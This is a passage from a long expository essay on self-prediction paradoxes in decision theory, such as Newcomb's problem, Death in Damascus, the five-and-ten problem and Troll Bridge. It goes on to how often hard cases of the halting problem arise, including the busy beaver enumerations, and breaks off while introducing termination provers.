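Two reasonable arguments lead to different choices. The million is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes always gains $1,000. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. Causal decision theory compares actions by what they cause, so its followers take both boxes. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's action as evidence about the world, so its followers take one.

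The problem is consistent whichever side is right, because the agent never learns the prediction. The agent's map from predictions to actions is therefore constant, and a constant map always has exactly one fixed point. Even an agent that wants to prove the predictor wrong can't do so reliably without knowing the prediction.

Now suppose that both boxes are transparent. The agent can see whether the million is there, which amounts to hearing the prediction. There are four possible policies:

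| Policy | If the million is there | If it is missing | Correct predictions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Take one | Take one | "One" | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Take both | Take both | "Both" | $1,000 |
| Do as predicted | Take one | Take both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Take both | Take one | None | Undefined |

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, discusses the last two rows in general terms. If the agent does the opposite of whatever prediction it hears, the problem can't be set up, because the predictor must either be inaccurate or not tell the agent its prediction. If the agent does as predicted, the predictor can control it by choosing which of two correct predictions to announce. However, the agent chooses its policy, and if it always takes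 one box, the predictor has only one correct prediction to announce.

A small change to the rules makes the transparent version consistent for every policy. The predictor puts in the million if the agent *would* take one box on seeing a million there. Each of the four policies determines whether the agent would do this, whatever it actually sees. An agent that takes both boxes when it sees the million and one box when it doesn't will find the box empty, take it alone and get nothing. The prediction that it would take both on seeing the million is still correct.

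### Death in Damascus

The agent who does the opposite in the transparent version has an odd policy that costs it money. In another problem, the agent does the opposite out of an ordinary wish to stay alive. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) takes this problem from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

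Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, and that a person dies if and only if the book correctly states the city where he will be. If the man could read the book, he would go to the other city, so his map from entries to cities would have no fixed point. He can't read it, so a correct entry exists, as in Newcomb's problem with a closed box. But he knows the book is reliable, so he can infer from his own intentions what it probably contains.

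Suppose that the book is right 99% of the time, and that the man is 70% sure he will go to Aleppo. He should think it 69.6% likely that the book names Aleppo. If he follows causal decision theory, he treats the entry as already fixed, so staying in Damascus gives him a 69.6% chance of survival and leaving gives him 30.4%. He therefore decides to stay. But once he is 70% sure that he will stay, the same calculation favours Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) calls the story one of the best-known illustrations of deliberation that changes course when its only new information comes from the deliberation itself. According to Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, the dilemma can send some decision theories into infinite loops.

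The calculation gives the man no reason to change course only when he assigns exactly 50% probability to each city. This is the equilibrium of matching pennies, with Death as the player who wants to match. The man still has no basis for choosing a city, and if he picks one anyway, he has only a 1% chance of survival.

He would do much better if he could toss a coin that Death can't predict. *Dicing with death* discusses a version that Arif Ahmed published in 2014, in which the coin is available for a small fee. Tossing it reduces the risk of death from about 1 to 1/2. Yet a man who follows causal decision theory and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city calculates that staying, leaving and tossing each give him a 50% chance of survival, so he won't pay. If the book is 99% accurate, about 10 of every 1,000 people who reason like this survive, compared with 500 of every 1,000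 who toss the coin.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) proposes functional decision theory. On this theory, an agent asks which *output of its decision procedure* would lead to the best result. Someone who reasons this way expects the book to match whichever city the procedure selects, so changing plans offers no escape, but the coin does. The proposal settles the man's deliberation, but he would still falsify any entry he could read.

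### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers have asked whether people's ability to defy forecasts limits what science can predict. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven 1965) considers a "contrapredictive" person, who cares more about surprising the predictor than about any difference between his options. He can defy a prediction without being told it if he can infer it from what the predictor does. For example, a driver who is refused insurance can infer what the insurer expects, and may respond by driving more carefully.

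In Scriven's main case, the predictor reveals nothing, but the person has all the predictor's information and enough time to calculate what it implies before he acts. If it implies that he will choose Aleppo, he works this out and chooses Damascus. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. Scriven concludes that such a person is unpredictable even if the predictor keeps the forecast secret.

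Expecting the opposite of whatever the information implies does not help the predictor, because the person can work that out too and will go against the predictor's final answer. A third party whose predictions the person ignores can do better. With two options, this observer can predict the person's choice, but with more options the observer can only rule one out. Scriven notes that a person with five options can falsify the predictions of up to four observers at once, provided the person knows what each observer knows.

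Scriven also argues that forecasts can fail without anyone wanting to defy them. Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote, but a tenth of the electorate would desert her if a published forecast had her winning. A forecast above 50% leads to a result of 45%, and a forecast below 50% leads to 55%, so no forecast is correct. Simon's argument does not apply, because the reaction jumps at 50%. Scriven thinks a jump there is plausible because that is where the forecast changes from defeat to victory. If only 3% of the electorate deserted her, however, a forecast of 52% would be correct.

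In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found that the argument about secret predictions tacitly assumes that the predictor and the person can both have enough time to finish calculating. The predictor must work out what the person will do, and the person must work out what the predictor will conclude, so each must account for any calculation the other does. For any given person, a predictor with enough additional computing power can finish first and be right. For any given predictor, some person can calculate longer and defy the prediction. It does not follow that there is a pair in which both finish, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that there is one.

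Scriven's argument shows that every predictor has someone it can't predict, just as every halting checker has some program it gets wrong. It doesn't show that there is a person whom no predictor can predict, which is what he wanted. Lewis and Richardson also consider a person who can calculate for as long as he needs. If such a person is possible, so is an equally unlimited predictor. If the two meet, neither can finish before the other, so both calculate forever and the person never acts.

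### What the paradox shows about determinism

The objection about computing time does not apply if the predictor has to announce its forecast. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red and a green light. The box flashes red if someone enters the prediction "green", and green if they enter "red". Anyone could build it from a switch and some wires, and it needs almost no computing power.

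The box seems to conflict with determinism, which holds that the state of the universe at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces and the position of every particle, and could therefore calculate the entire future. If it entered its forecast into the box, the forecast would be false.

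The box itself involves no contradiction, since its behaviour is entirely deterministic. Ismael argues that determinism does not make such an intelligence possible inside the universe. To calculate what the box will do ten seconds from now, one has to know about everything that could reach it by then. Nothing travels faster than light, so this includes anything within about three million kilometres. Information from the edge of that region also takes ten seconds to arrive, so one has all the necessary information only when the ten seconds are over.

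This is a real limit on prediction, and it arises because, as Ismael also points out, the forecast is one of the causes of what it forecasts. The box has little to do with this limit, since in practice one can shield a box from outside influences and the forecast still fails. A colleague who sees which forecast somebody enters, and keeps quiet, can predict the light every time.

The paradox therefore shows that determinism does not guarantee a correct *announced* forecast of every event. Scriven similarly concludes that one can explain such a choice afterwards without having been able to predict it. The paradox doesn't show that the laws leave the outcome open, or that nobody could know it in advance. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and denies that the paradox has any implication for determinism. This is right if determinism is a claim about laws. But many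 people, including Scriven, have discussed a version that equates determinism with predictability in principle, and the box counts against that version if the predictor must reveal its forecasts.

*The Paradox of Predictability* (Ismael 2016) uses Scriven's argument to defend a kind of freedom, the ability to act against any prediction one hears. Some questions have the reverse structure. If a machine has to answer "What answer are you about to display?", anything it displays is correct. Ismael compares decisions to answers of this kind, because whatever I decide to do is what I decide to do. Other people can try to predict my decision, while I can settle it without any risk of being wrong.

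### The five-and-ten problem

That freedom causes a problem for an agent that tries to prove what it will do. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program A that makes this choice by searching for proofs. A has access to its own source code and to that of a simple program U, which returns the value of whichever bill A takes.

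```
program A:
    spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A takes 5, then U = x, and if A takes 10, then U = y"
    if some proof has x greater than y:
        take 5
    otherwise:
        take 10
```

If the search is long enough, the program always takes the $5, even though it does so only if it can prove that this is better. This happens because in logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Let S be the sentence "if A takes 5, then U = 5, and if A takes 10, then U = 0", and let T be the formal system in which A looks for proofs.

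1. Suppose that T proves S. Then A finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes 5.
2. So U = 5, and the first half of S is true.
3. A does not take 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. T can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so T proves that if T proves S, then S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.

A then finds this proof and takes the $5. Everything A has proved is true, including the statement that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. Researchers call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't correct the error, because A never takes the $10 and so never gets evidence against its conclusion.

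The program breaks the symmetry between the bills by taking 5 when it finds a proof and 10 when it doesn't. An agent could instead accept any proof about what its two actions lead to and take whichever bill is worth more according to the proof. If it searches short proofs first, it finds the obvious proof that the bills are worth 5 and 10, and takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this isn't reliable, because spurious proofs can be short too and hardly get longer when the world becomes more complicated. If we replace U with a program that does the same thing in a roundabout way, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

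They also consider giving the agent some uncertainty about its own action. An agent that calculates expected values needs this anyway, since it can't condition on an action that has probability zero. But this may not help if the uncertainty comes from the wrong source. An agent that nearly always turns left might think it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would also do other crazy things. It would then turn left to avoid those, whatever was on the right.

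Forcing the agent to occasionally try each action at random gives it real experience of the alternatives, but that experience can still mislead it. Suppose an employer can read job applicants' source code and wants a guard who doesn't steal. A rare random theft may go unpunished, because the employer could not have foreseen it or treats it as a one-off. An applicant that learned from such thefts that stealing is profitable, and then adopted a policy of stealing, would not get the job.

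People have no trouble taking the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect advanced machines to have trouble with it either. They use the problem to show that we lack a precise account of what it means to consider an action one won't take. The problem contains no adversary, and nothing in the environment queries the agent or responds to its reasoning.

### Nesov's diagonal step

One remedy for spurious proofs is to keep the agent from learning its own action before it acts. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) proposes doing this with the construction from the halting proof. Before deciding, the agent searches for proofs about its own action, and if it finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action. If T proves only true sentences, the agent can never find such a proof, since its reaction would make the proved sentence false.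 So the rule never changes what the agent does, but it ensures that T can't prove, early in the search, that the agent will reject an option.

Nesov's example is Newcomb's problem with closed boxes, written as a short program that calls the agent to determine both the contents of the box and the reward. Call taking one box action 1 and taking both action 2. The agent should find two statements:

- If it takes action 1, it gets $1,000,000.
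- If it takes action 2, it gets $1,000.

Both follow directly from the world's program for any agent program that always returns 1 or 2. But if the agent takes both boxes, "if it takes action 1, it gets $0" is also true. An agent whose search found this statement first would take both boxes, which would make the statement true.

The agent can exclude this outcome if it knows how long its search needs to be:

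1. Let L be the length of the longer of the two intended proofs. The agent goes through all proofs in order of length.
2. Let N be the number of steps by which it has covered every proof up to length L. It will have found both intended statements by then, so it needs protection for N steps.
3. Suppose that within N steps it also found the spurious statement that action 1 gets $0. Action 1 would then lead to both $1,000,000 and $0, which is impossible, so a few more lines prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. The combined proof is slightly longer than 2L.
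4. Let M be the number of steps by which the search has covered every proof of that length. If the diagonal step looks through M steps, it finds the combined proof, and the agent takes action 1.
5. T would then have proved something false. So if T proves only true sentences, the agent never finds the spurious statement within N steps.

The agent therefore acts on the intended statements and takes one box. The same rule protects it in the five-and-ten problem, where the sentence S and the fact that taking the $10 gives $10 would together prove that the agent doesn't take the $10.

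The protection takes a lot of computation because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so doubling the length roughly squares the number. If the agent needs a million steps to find its reasons, it needs about a trillion to make sure that they are the right ones. Nesov describes an ideal version in which the agent has an oracle that immediately determines whether T proves a sentence. That agent needs no step limits, but nobody can build it.

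A commenter, endoself, pointed out that the limit N is part of the agent's program, so a larger N may also lengthen the proofs about the agent and so increase L. For some agents, then, no limit may be large enough. Nesov agreed that this was possible, but replied that L doesn't depend on N in his example. In general, he said, the argument needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the agent adopts the larger limit M.

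In Newcomb's problem this holds because the proofs don't use any details of how the agent works. It could fail if the predictor filled the box only after simulating the agent step by step. A proof that traced every step of the simulation would be at least as long as the agent's search, so L would be at least M, but the argument requires M to be far larger than L. The agent would then need a shorter proof about the predictor.

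### A strong agent and a weak predictor

The diagonal step concerns what the agent knows about itself, but an agent can also do worse by knowing too much about a predictor. In the problem of the agent that simulates its predictor, an agent facing Newcomb's problem has far more computing power than the predictor. It can simulate the predictor to learn what is in the closed box, and whatever it finds, taking both boxes gains it an extra $1,000. If the predictor can foresee this, it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 where a simpler agent would have got a million.

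The agent in effect makes the closed box transparent by simulating the predictor. Its policy is then to take both boxes whatever it sees. This policy has a fixed point, the prediction that the agent takes both boxes, so the prediction is correct. The agent is worse off only because it knows the prediction before it chooses. An agent that looked and still took one box would do well if the weak predictor could establish that it would take one box.

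Nesov suggests a way to bring this about. The predictor uses its available computing power to look for a proof that the agent will take one box, and predicts both boxes if it finds none, so a prediction of one box is always correct. The agent adds a diagonal step, in which it takes both boxes if it proves within M steps that the predictor will predict one box. Since this would make the predictor's proof wrong, the agent can't find such a proof within M steps. It may still be able to prove the *conditional* statement that if it takes one box, the predictor will have predicted one box, which is enough reason to take one box.

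Wei Dai, another participant, objected that the agent can always prove what the predictor does by running it and recording the steps, so an agent that searches through all short enough proofs would find this one. Nesov replied that the agent must act before its search gets that far. M is therefore very small compared with what the agent could do, and the agent decides as soon as it finds the conditional statement. He said it was still an open problem to formalise the argument and prove that the agent takes one box and the predictor foresees it.

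Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are predictors whose decisions it should avoid proving. Nesov had no complete procedure, but he speculated that an agent might avoid proving *any* fact outright while still being able to prove what would follow from each of its actions.

This problem can arise even when the predictor is weak and the agent is not trying to oppose it. For example, a bank that lends by a simple published rule is a weak predictor of whether people will repay. A borrower who can work out the bank's decision in advance has no reason to base her choice about repaying on that decision. If the bank foresees that she will default once she has the money, it refuses the loan. She would be better off if the bank could see that she would repay anyway.

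### Troll Bridge

An agent that takes an action because it has proved that it won't is acting for a strange reason, and a hostile environment can punish it for this. In Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent can cross a bridge to reach its goal, for a payoff of 10, or wade through a stream, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the purely logical version, crossing "for a dumb reason" means that the agent crosses and its formal system T is inconsistent.

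The agent looks for proofs of what each action leads to and takes the action with the highest proven value. T is in fact consistent, so crossing would be safe. But the agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that I cross, and suppose that T proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. I would cross only if T had proved that crossing leads to something better, namely 10 or 0.
3. So T assigns two different values to the crossing. Since I do cross, T can also verify that I cross, and T is therefore inconsistent.
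4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing leads to −10.
5. Hence if T proves that crossing leads to −10, this is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves it.

The agent therefore wades through the stream. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, which makes it certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the decision itself, because an agent that demands proof can't prove that T is consistent.

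The same problem arises for an agent that weighs probabilities. In the probabilistic version, the agent calculates expected values but follows the "chicken rule", which resembles Nesov's diagonal step and makes the agent take any action to which it gives probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing leads to the explosion, so it ignores the possible gain from crossing safely, even if that gain is 10 points and the explosion would lose it only a millionth of a point.

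Forcing the agent to occasionally cross at random doesn't help if the troll treats random crossings as dumb too. Demski adds, without proof, that an agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, learn that crossing is rewarded, and eventually find the argument and stop crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards can keep crossing if it starts out confident enough.

Demski calls the result a catch-22, because the chicken rule prevents spurious proofs but also leads to the failure at the bridge. One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because if it could cross only by having proved something it can't consistently prove, it had better not cross. Demski replied that a chess player should work out what follows from a move before judging whether the move is crazy. Otherwise, she may avoid a good move only because she thinks a crazy player would make it.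 The comparison is more convincing for the agent that weighs probabilities, because that agent is free to take a calculated risk.

Another commenter noted that the logical version depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. Demski answered that one can adapt the troll to each agent's program. The argument then still works, but each agent needs its own troll. Demski doesn't claim that such cases are common, and uses the problem to test theories about what would happen if an agent acted otherwise.

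### Which of these problems need a contrived case

This table sorts the problems by whether they need a pathological instance:

| Problem | What opposes the prediction or the agent | Contrived case needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, closed boxes | Nothing | No, and a correct prediction always exists |
| Newcomb, transparent boxes | The agent's own policy of doing the opposite | Yes |
| Death in Damascus | The man's wish to live | No opposing device, but an extremely good predictor |
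| Paradox of predictability | A device or person set on defying the forecast | Yes, except where ordinary reactions jump at a threshold |
| Five-and-ten | Nothing | No |
| Agent simulates predictor | Nothing | No |
| Troll Bridge | A troll that punishes the agent's reason for acting | Yes, one fitted to each agent |

Troll Bridge is only loosely a pathological instance, because the troll doesn't try to make a prediction false. It reacts to how the agent reached its decision, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do.

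In the five-and-ten problem and the problem of the weak predictor, an unusual agent faces an ordinary world. The first agent chooses by searching for proofs about its own program, and the second can calculate a prediction about itself before it acts. Both problems would remain even if these agents never met trolls or contrary devices, but changing how the agents reason might solve them.

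## How often undecided programs turn up when programs are counted

Every halting checker fails on infinitely many programs, but those programs may still be a tiny share of all programs. Researchers have measured this share by calculating how a typical program behaves as programs get larger, and by listing all programs of a small size and trying to determine whether each one halts.

### A checker that settles almost every program

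A problem is decidable on almost all instances if some checker never gives a wrong verdict and outputs "don't know" on a share of instances that shrinks towards zero as the instances get larger. A set B of programs has asymptotic probability one if the proportion of programs of size n that belong to B approaches 1 as n grows. The checker has to answer correctly on such a set and recognise which programs are in it.

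Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013, first published in 2006) that halting is decidable in this sense for one common kind of Turing machine. Its tape has a left edge and is infinite to the right, and every cell holds a 0 or a 1. A head stands on one cell at a time. The program is a table with two entries for each of its n states, one for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, which may be a special halt state. If the head tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off the tape, and the computation ends without counting as halting.

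The checker runs the program on a tape of 0s until it halts, falls off the tape or enters some state for the second time, which takes at most n steps. If a state repeats, the checker replies "don't know". Otherwise it has seen the answer. It settles almost every program for these reasons:

1. A random table with very many states sends the machine to a new state almost every time, so for any fixed number of steps, a repeat becomes less and less likely as n grows.
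2. While the machine keeps entering new states, half of the possible tables move the head left at each step and half move it right. The head therefore moves as if somebody tossed a coin for each step.
3. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a random walk returns to any given position with probability 1. So the head eventually falls off the edge.

Half of all programs fall off on their first step. A random walk falls off within 100 steps with probability about 92%, and within 10,000 steps with probability about 99%. In a machine with half a million states, the chance of repeating a state or halting within the first 100 steps is only about 1%, so the checker settles more than 90% of machines of that size.

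The checker works because nearly all random programs crash before they do anything of interest, not because it analyses them. Almost none of them halt, so a checker that always returned "does not halt" would also be right about nearly all of them. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that these crashes also settle other undecidable questions for almost every program, such as whether it halts on only finitely many inputs.

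### Why the share depends on the machine

On a tape that is infinite in both directions, the head can't fall off, and the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this unsatisfactory, because results about computability shouldn't depend on the choice of machine. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) also left the question open for such tapes. A much weaker result holds for either kind of tape. A checker can read a program's table and recognise when no entry leads to the halt state, in which case the program never halts. Each of the 2n entries in a random table avoids the halt state with probability n/(n+1), so the proportion of such programs approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows.

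A problem can also look easy only because of how programs are counted. If we count every text with a syntax error as a C++ program that does nothing, then almost all C++ programs do nothing, because far more texts contain syntax errors than don't.

Under another convention, the share of programs on which a checker fails does not shrink to zero as programs get longer. Suppose programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and any text after the end of a program is ignored. For any checker, there is a program that obtains its own full text, including the ignored part, runs the checker on it and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If this program is c bits long, then a fraction 1/2^c of all longer texts of any given length begin with it, and the checker fails on every one of them. The fraction is tiny, since c might be several thousand, but it is the same at every length. So no checker can decide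 halting on almost all programs in this language. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) studies this kind of difference between universal programming systems, in some of which no checker can settle halting on almost all instances.

The opposing program thus makes up a fixed share of the programs in one language but a vanishing share of Turing machine tables, although both can express the same computations. A claim such as "almost all programs are easy" depends partly on the notation, so it is poor evidence about the programs people have reason to check.

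### A limit on how rare the hard programs can be

Alexander Rybalov proved that no checker can settle halting on a set of programs if the share of programs outside the set shrinks at least exponentially as states are added. This holds whatever kind of tape the machine has.

The reason is that small programs reappear inside larger ones. Suppose a checker abstains on only one in 2^n of the n-state programs, and we want to know whether a five-state program M halts. We can add 95 states that M never enters and fill in their transitions however we like. The resulting programs all behave exactly like M, and they make up about one in 10^26 of all 100-state programs. The checker abstains on only about one in 10^30, so it must answer for nearly all of these copies. We could therefore try larger and larger copies of M until the checker answered for one, and that answer would also be right for M. This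 works for every program M, so it would solve the halting problem.

Hamkins and Miasnikov's checker is consistent with this limit because the share of programs it leaves out shrinks much more slowly.

### Every machine with five states

Counting all programs of one small size avoids the question of what happens as program size grows. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when started on a tape of 0s that is infinite in both directions. If we know S(n), we can decide whether any n-state machine halts on this tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt. So no program can compute S(n) for every n. The search for its values is called the busy beaver game.

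Radó wrote in 1963 that the case of four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107 in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that no halting five-state machine runs longer. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that none does.

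There are about 16.7 trillion tables with five states, but many of them are equivalent for this purpose. If a machine's first entry keeps it in its starting state while the head moves right, it does this forever and never uses its other nine entries. One argument then covers all 794 billion ways of filling those in. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define an entry only when the machine first needs it, and count machines that differ only in the names of their states once. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt. The table groups them by the method that settled them:

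| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Run the machine until it halts or is clearly in a loop | 175,373,810 |
| Closed set based on short strings of symbols | 6,005,142 |
| Closed set based on repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 |
| Closed set described by a finite automaton | 23 |
| Closed set described by an automaton that also keeps a numerical weight | 17 |
| Run the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps until it halts | 183 |
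| Reuse the proof for a nearly identical machine | 24 |
| Separate proof for the individual machine | 13 |

Most of the machines that never halt get stuck in loops. The loop method also detects machines that repeat the same pattern further and further along the tape.

A closed set is a collection of possible situations, each consisting of the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. It must contain the starting situation and the next situation after each of its members, and it must not contain any situation in which the machine halts. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever. The set may include many situations that never arise, which makes it easier to describe. For example, if a machine halts only when it reads a 0 in state E, and we can show that the head is always on a 1 in that state, we don't need to know anything else about the tape. Like the analysis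 that Steinhardt proposed for self-modifying programs, the method sometimes fails to settle whether a machine halts, but it never gives a wrong answer.

### The thirteen that needed their own proofs

Georgi Georgiev, a programmer known as Skelet, had already listed all 13 remaining machines in 2003, either as unsolved or as ones he thought he could settle by hand. Skelet #1 enters an ordinary loop after about 5.42 × 10^51 steps, and each round of the loop takes more than 8 billion steps. Skelet #10 runs two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), and would halt if the counters ever got out of sync. Skelet #17 keeps a list of numbers on its tape and halts only if the first two are 0 and all the others are even. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Chris Xu, 2024) also gives a separate proof that this never happens.

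These machines are some of the ways to fill in a table with ten entries. Nobody designed them to be difficult, and none of them runs a checker or reacts to a verdict. They were difficult because each one does something that a general method didn't capture.

Since 13 of the proofs are intricate and the rest involve many millions of cases, a mistake would be easy to miss. In spring 2024 a contributor called mxdys released a version for Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Coq lists the machines itself, so readers don't have to trust an outside list, and it runs methods that it has checked are correct. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq has to check only the 121-line file that contains the definitions and the theorem. Coq specialists also reviewed the proof to make sure it didn't rely on a bug in Coq. According to *TMBR* (2026), a newsletter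 on the collaboration's BusyBeaverWiki, a translation of the proof into Lean, another proof checker, was completed with the AI model Claude on 25 July 2026.

The result doesn't conflict with the halting theorem, because the theorem allows a checker for finitely many machines. The general methods may leave new machines unsettled at each larger size, and they do leave some unsettled at six states.

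### Six states and problems in number theory

The same simplifications leave about 33 billion six-state machines to consider. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 1,303 of them, about one in 25 million, as unresolved on 30 October 2026. The count is 608 if equivalent machines count once, and the page also gives an informal count of 998. Progress has sped up recently, and the wiki's September 2026 newsletter attributes much of this to AI solvers.

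Simulation can't settle all of the remaining machines. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than a tower of 10s (10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on) whose height is the value of a second tower. The height of the second tower is the value of a third, which has about eight 10s.

For some of the remaining machines, the question of whether they halt is also an open problem in number theory. The best known is Antihydra, which the collaboration identified in June 2024. It starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, 681. Antihydra halts if the count of odd numbers ever exceeds twice the count of even numbers. The first twelve terms include eight even numbers and four odd ones.

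If even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails, Antihydra would almost certainly run forever. Its score starts at 0, gains 2 for every even number and loses 1 for every odd one. The machine halts if the score reaches −1, but the score would rise by half a point per step on average. Let r be the probability that the score ever falls one point below its current value. The next number is odd with probability 1/2, which lowers the score by one immediately. Otherwise the score rises by two and must then fall by three, which happens with probability r³. So r = 1/2 + r³/2, and the relevant solution is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. From a score of n, the chance of ever halting is r^(n+1). BusyBeaverWiki applies this formula to the score reached in simulation, about 137 billion, and gets a probability below 1 in 10^28,000,000,000.

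This is strong evidence but not a proof, because the sequence is deterministic and nobody has proved that its parities keep resembling coin tosses. The rule is similar to the one in the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers x by 3x + 1 always leads to 1. That conjecture is also unproved. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that, under poor probabilistic models, some machines that never halt have appeared certain to halt.

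Another unresolved machine works with pairs of numbers (a, b), starting from (1, 2). If a is at least b, the next pair is (a − b, 4b + 2), and otherwise it is (2a + 1, b − a). The pairs continue (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4), (1, 18) and so on, and the machine halts if the two numbers are ever equal. Random models suggest that they never will be. For one other machine, the estimated chance of halting is 2/5, so nobody can confidently guess whether it halts.

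These machines don't consult a checker, and their behaviour doesn't depend on what anyone predicts. Unlike the program P in the halting proof, they are hard for everyone to predict.

None of these programs is undecidable, since no single program is, and someone may yet settle one of them. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they present this as continuing the tradition of Radó and Brady, whose pessimism turned out to be wrong.

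### Machines that set theory cannot settle

For some larger machines, we know that the usual methods of proof can't determine whether they halt. Almost all ordinary mathematics can be carried out in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. One such machine goes through all proofs in ZFC and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever. But ZFC can't prove that it does, since this would prove ZFC's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. And if ZFC proves only true statements, it can't prove that the machine halts either.

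Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. It relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman whose proof is unpublished. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states in the same month with a different machine. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record later fell from 432 states to 335, 254, 230 and finally 215 in October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, and its formal proof was written with Claude's help.

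The designers of these machines write a proof search in a special language, translate it into a table of states and look for ways to shrink the table. There are 861^430 tables with 215 states, a number with 1,263 digits, so nobody would have found this one by trying tables at random. The machine only searches for proofs and doesn't contradict anybody. The self-referential sentence occurs in Gödel's argument about ZFC. Someone who trusts ZFC can conclude at once that the machine never halts, just as Bob could certify a program that the system he trusted could not.

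The 215-state record comes from a machine designed for the purpose, and ZFC may fail to settle much smaller machines. Aaronson's 2020 survey, *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, conjectured that ZFC can't determine S(20). After the discovery of the enormous six-state running times, Aaronson (2025), in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, considered lowering this to seven, eight or nine states. If he is right, there are machines of that size that no one designed and that ZFC can't settle. So far nobody has shown that ZFC can't settle any particular machine of that size, and ZFC is known to settle all machines only up to five states.

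### Random, written and trained programs

The enumerations show that a program can be hard to predict without containing a copy of its predictor. A developer who excluded every program that consults the checker would still face cases like Antihydra, where a program's behaviour depends on an unsolved mathematical question. Such programs can be very short. A Turing machine with 25 states can encode Goldbach's conjecture, and one with 15 can encode a conjecture by Paul Erdős.

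The proportions don't carry over to software, however. A table filled in at random usually crashes or loops, whereas programmers throw away code that does this. They also tend to write loops they understand, such as one that goes through a list once, and have little reason to write one that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Written programs are therefore often easier to analyse than random ones, but the only way to find out how often a checker succeeds on them is to run checkers on real code.

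Training is different again because it searches for programs that score well. In the busy beaver hunt, only 183 of the 181 million five-state machines needed the long simulation before they halted, so a random sample of a thousand would probably contain none of them. But people searching for long running times found the winner in 1989, long before anyone could analyse all the others. Similarly, training may find systems that are very rare among all possible settings of a network's weights, and we can learn little about them from the typical setting.

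The analogy is limited because a standard network always halts. The hard questions about such a network concern its outputs, and counts of halting machines don't measure how hard those questions are.

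## What happens when real software is checked

Programmers usually want their software to finish, so they write loops that stop for a reason. Tools called termination provers look for that reason. They face the same undecidable problem as any halting checker, but they are used on programs that people actually write.

### How a termination prover works

Take this loop, where x and y can start as any whole numbers:

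```
while x < y:
    x = x + 2
    y = y + 1
```

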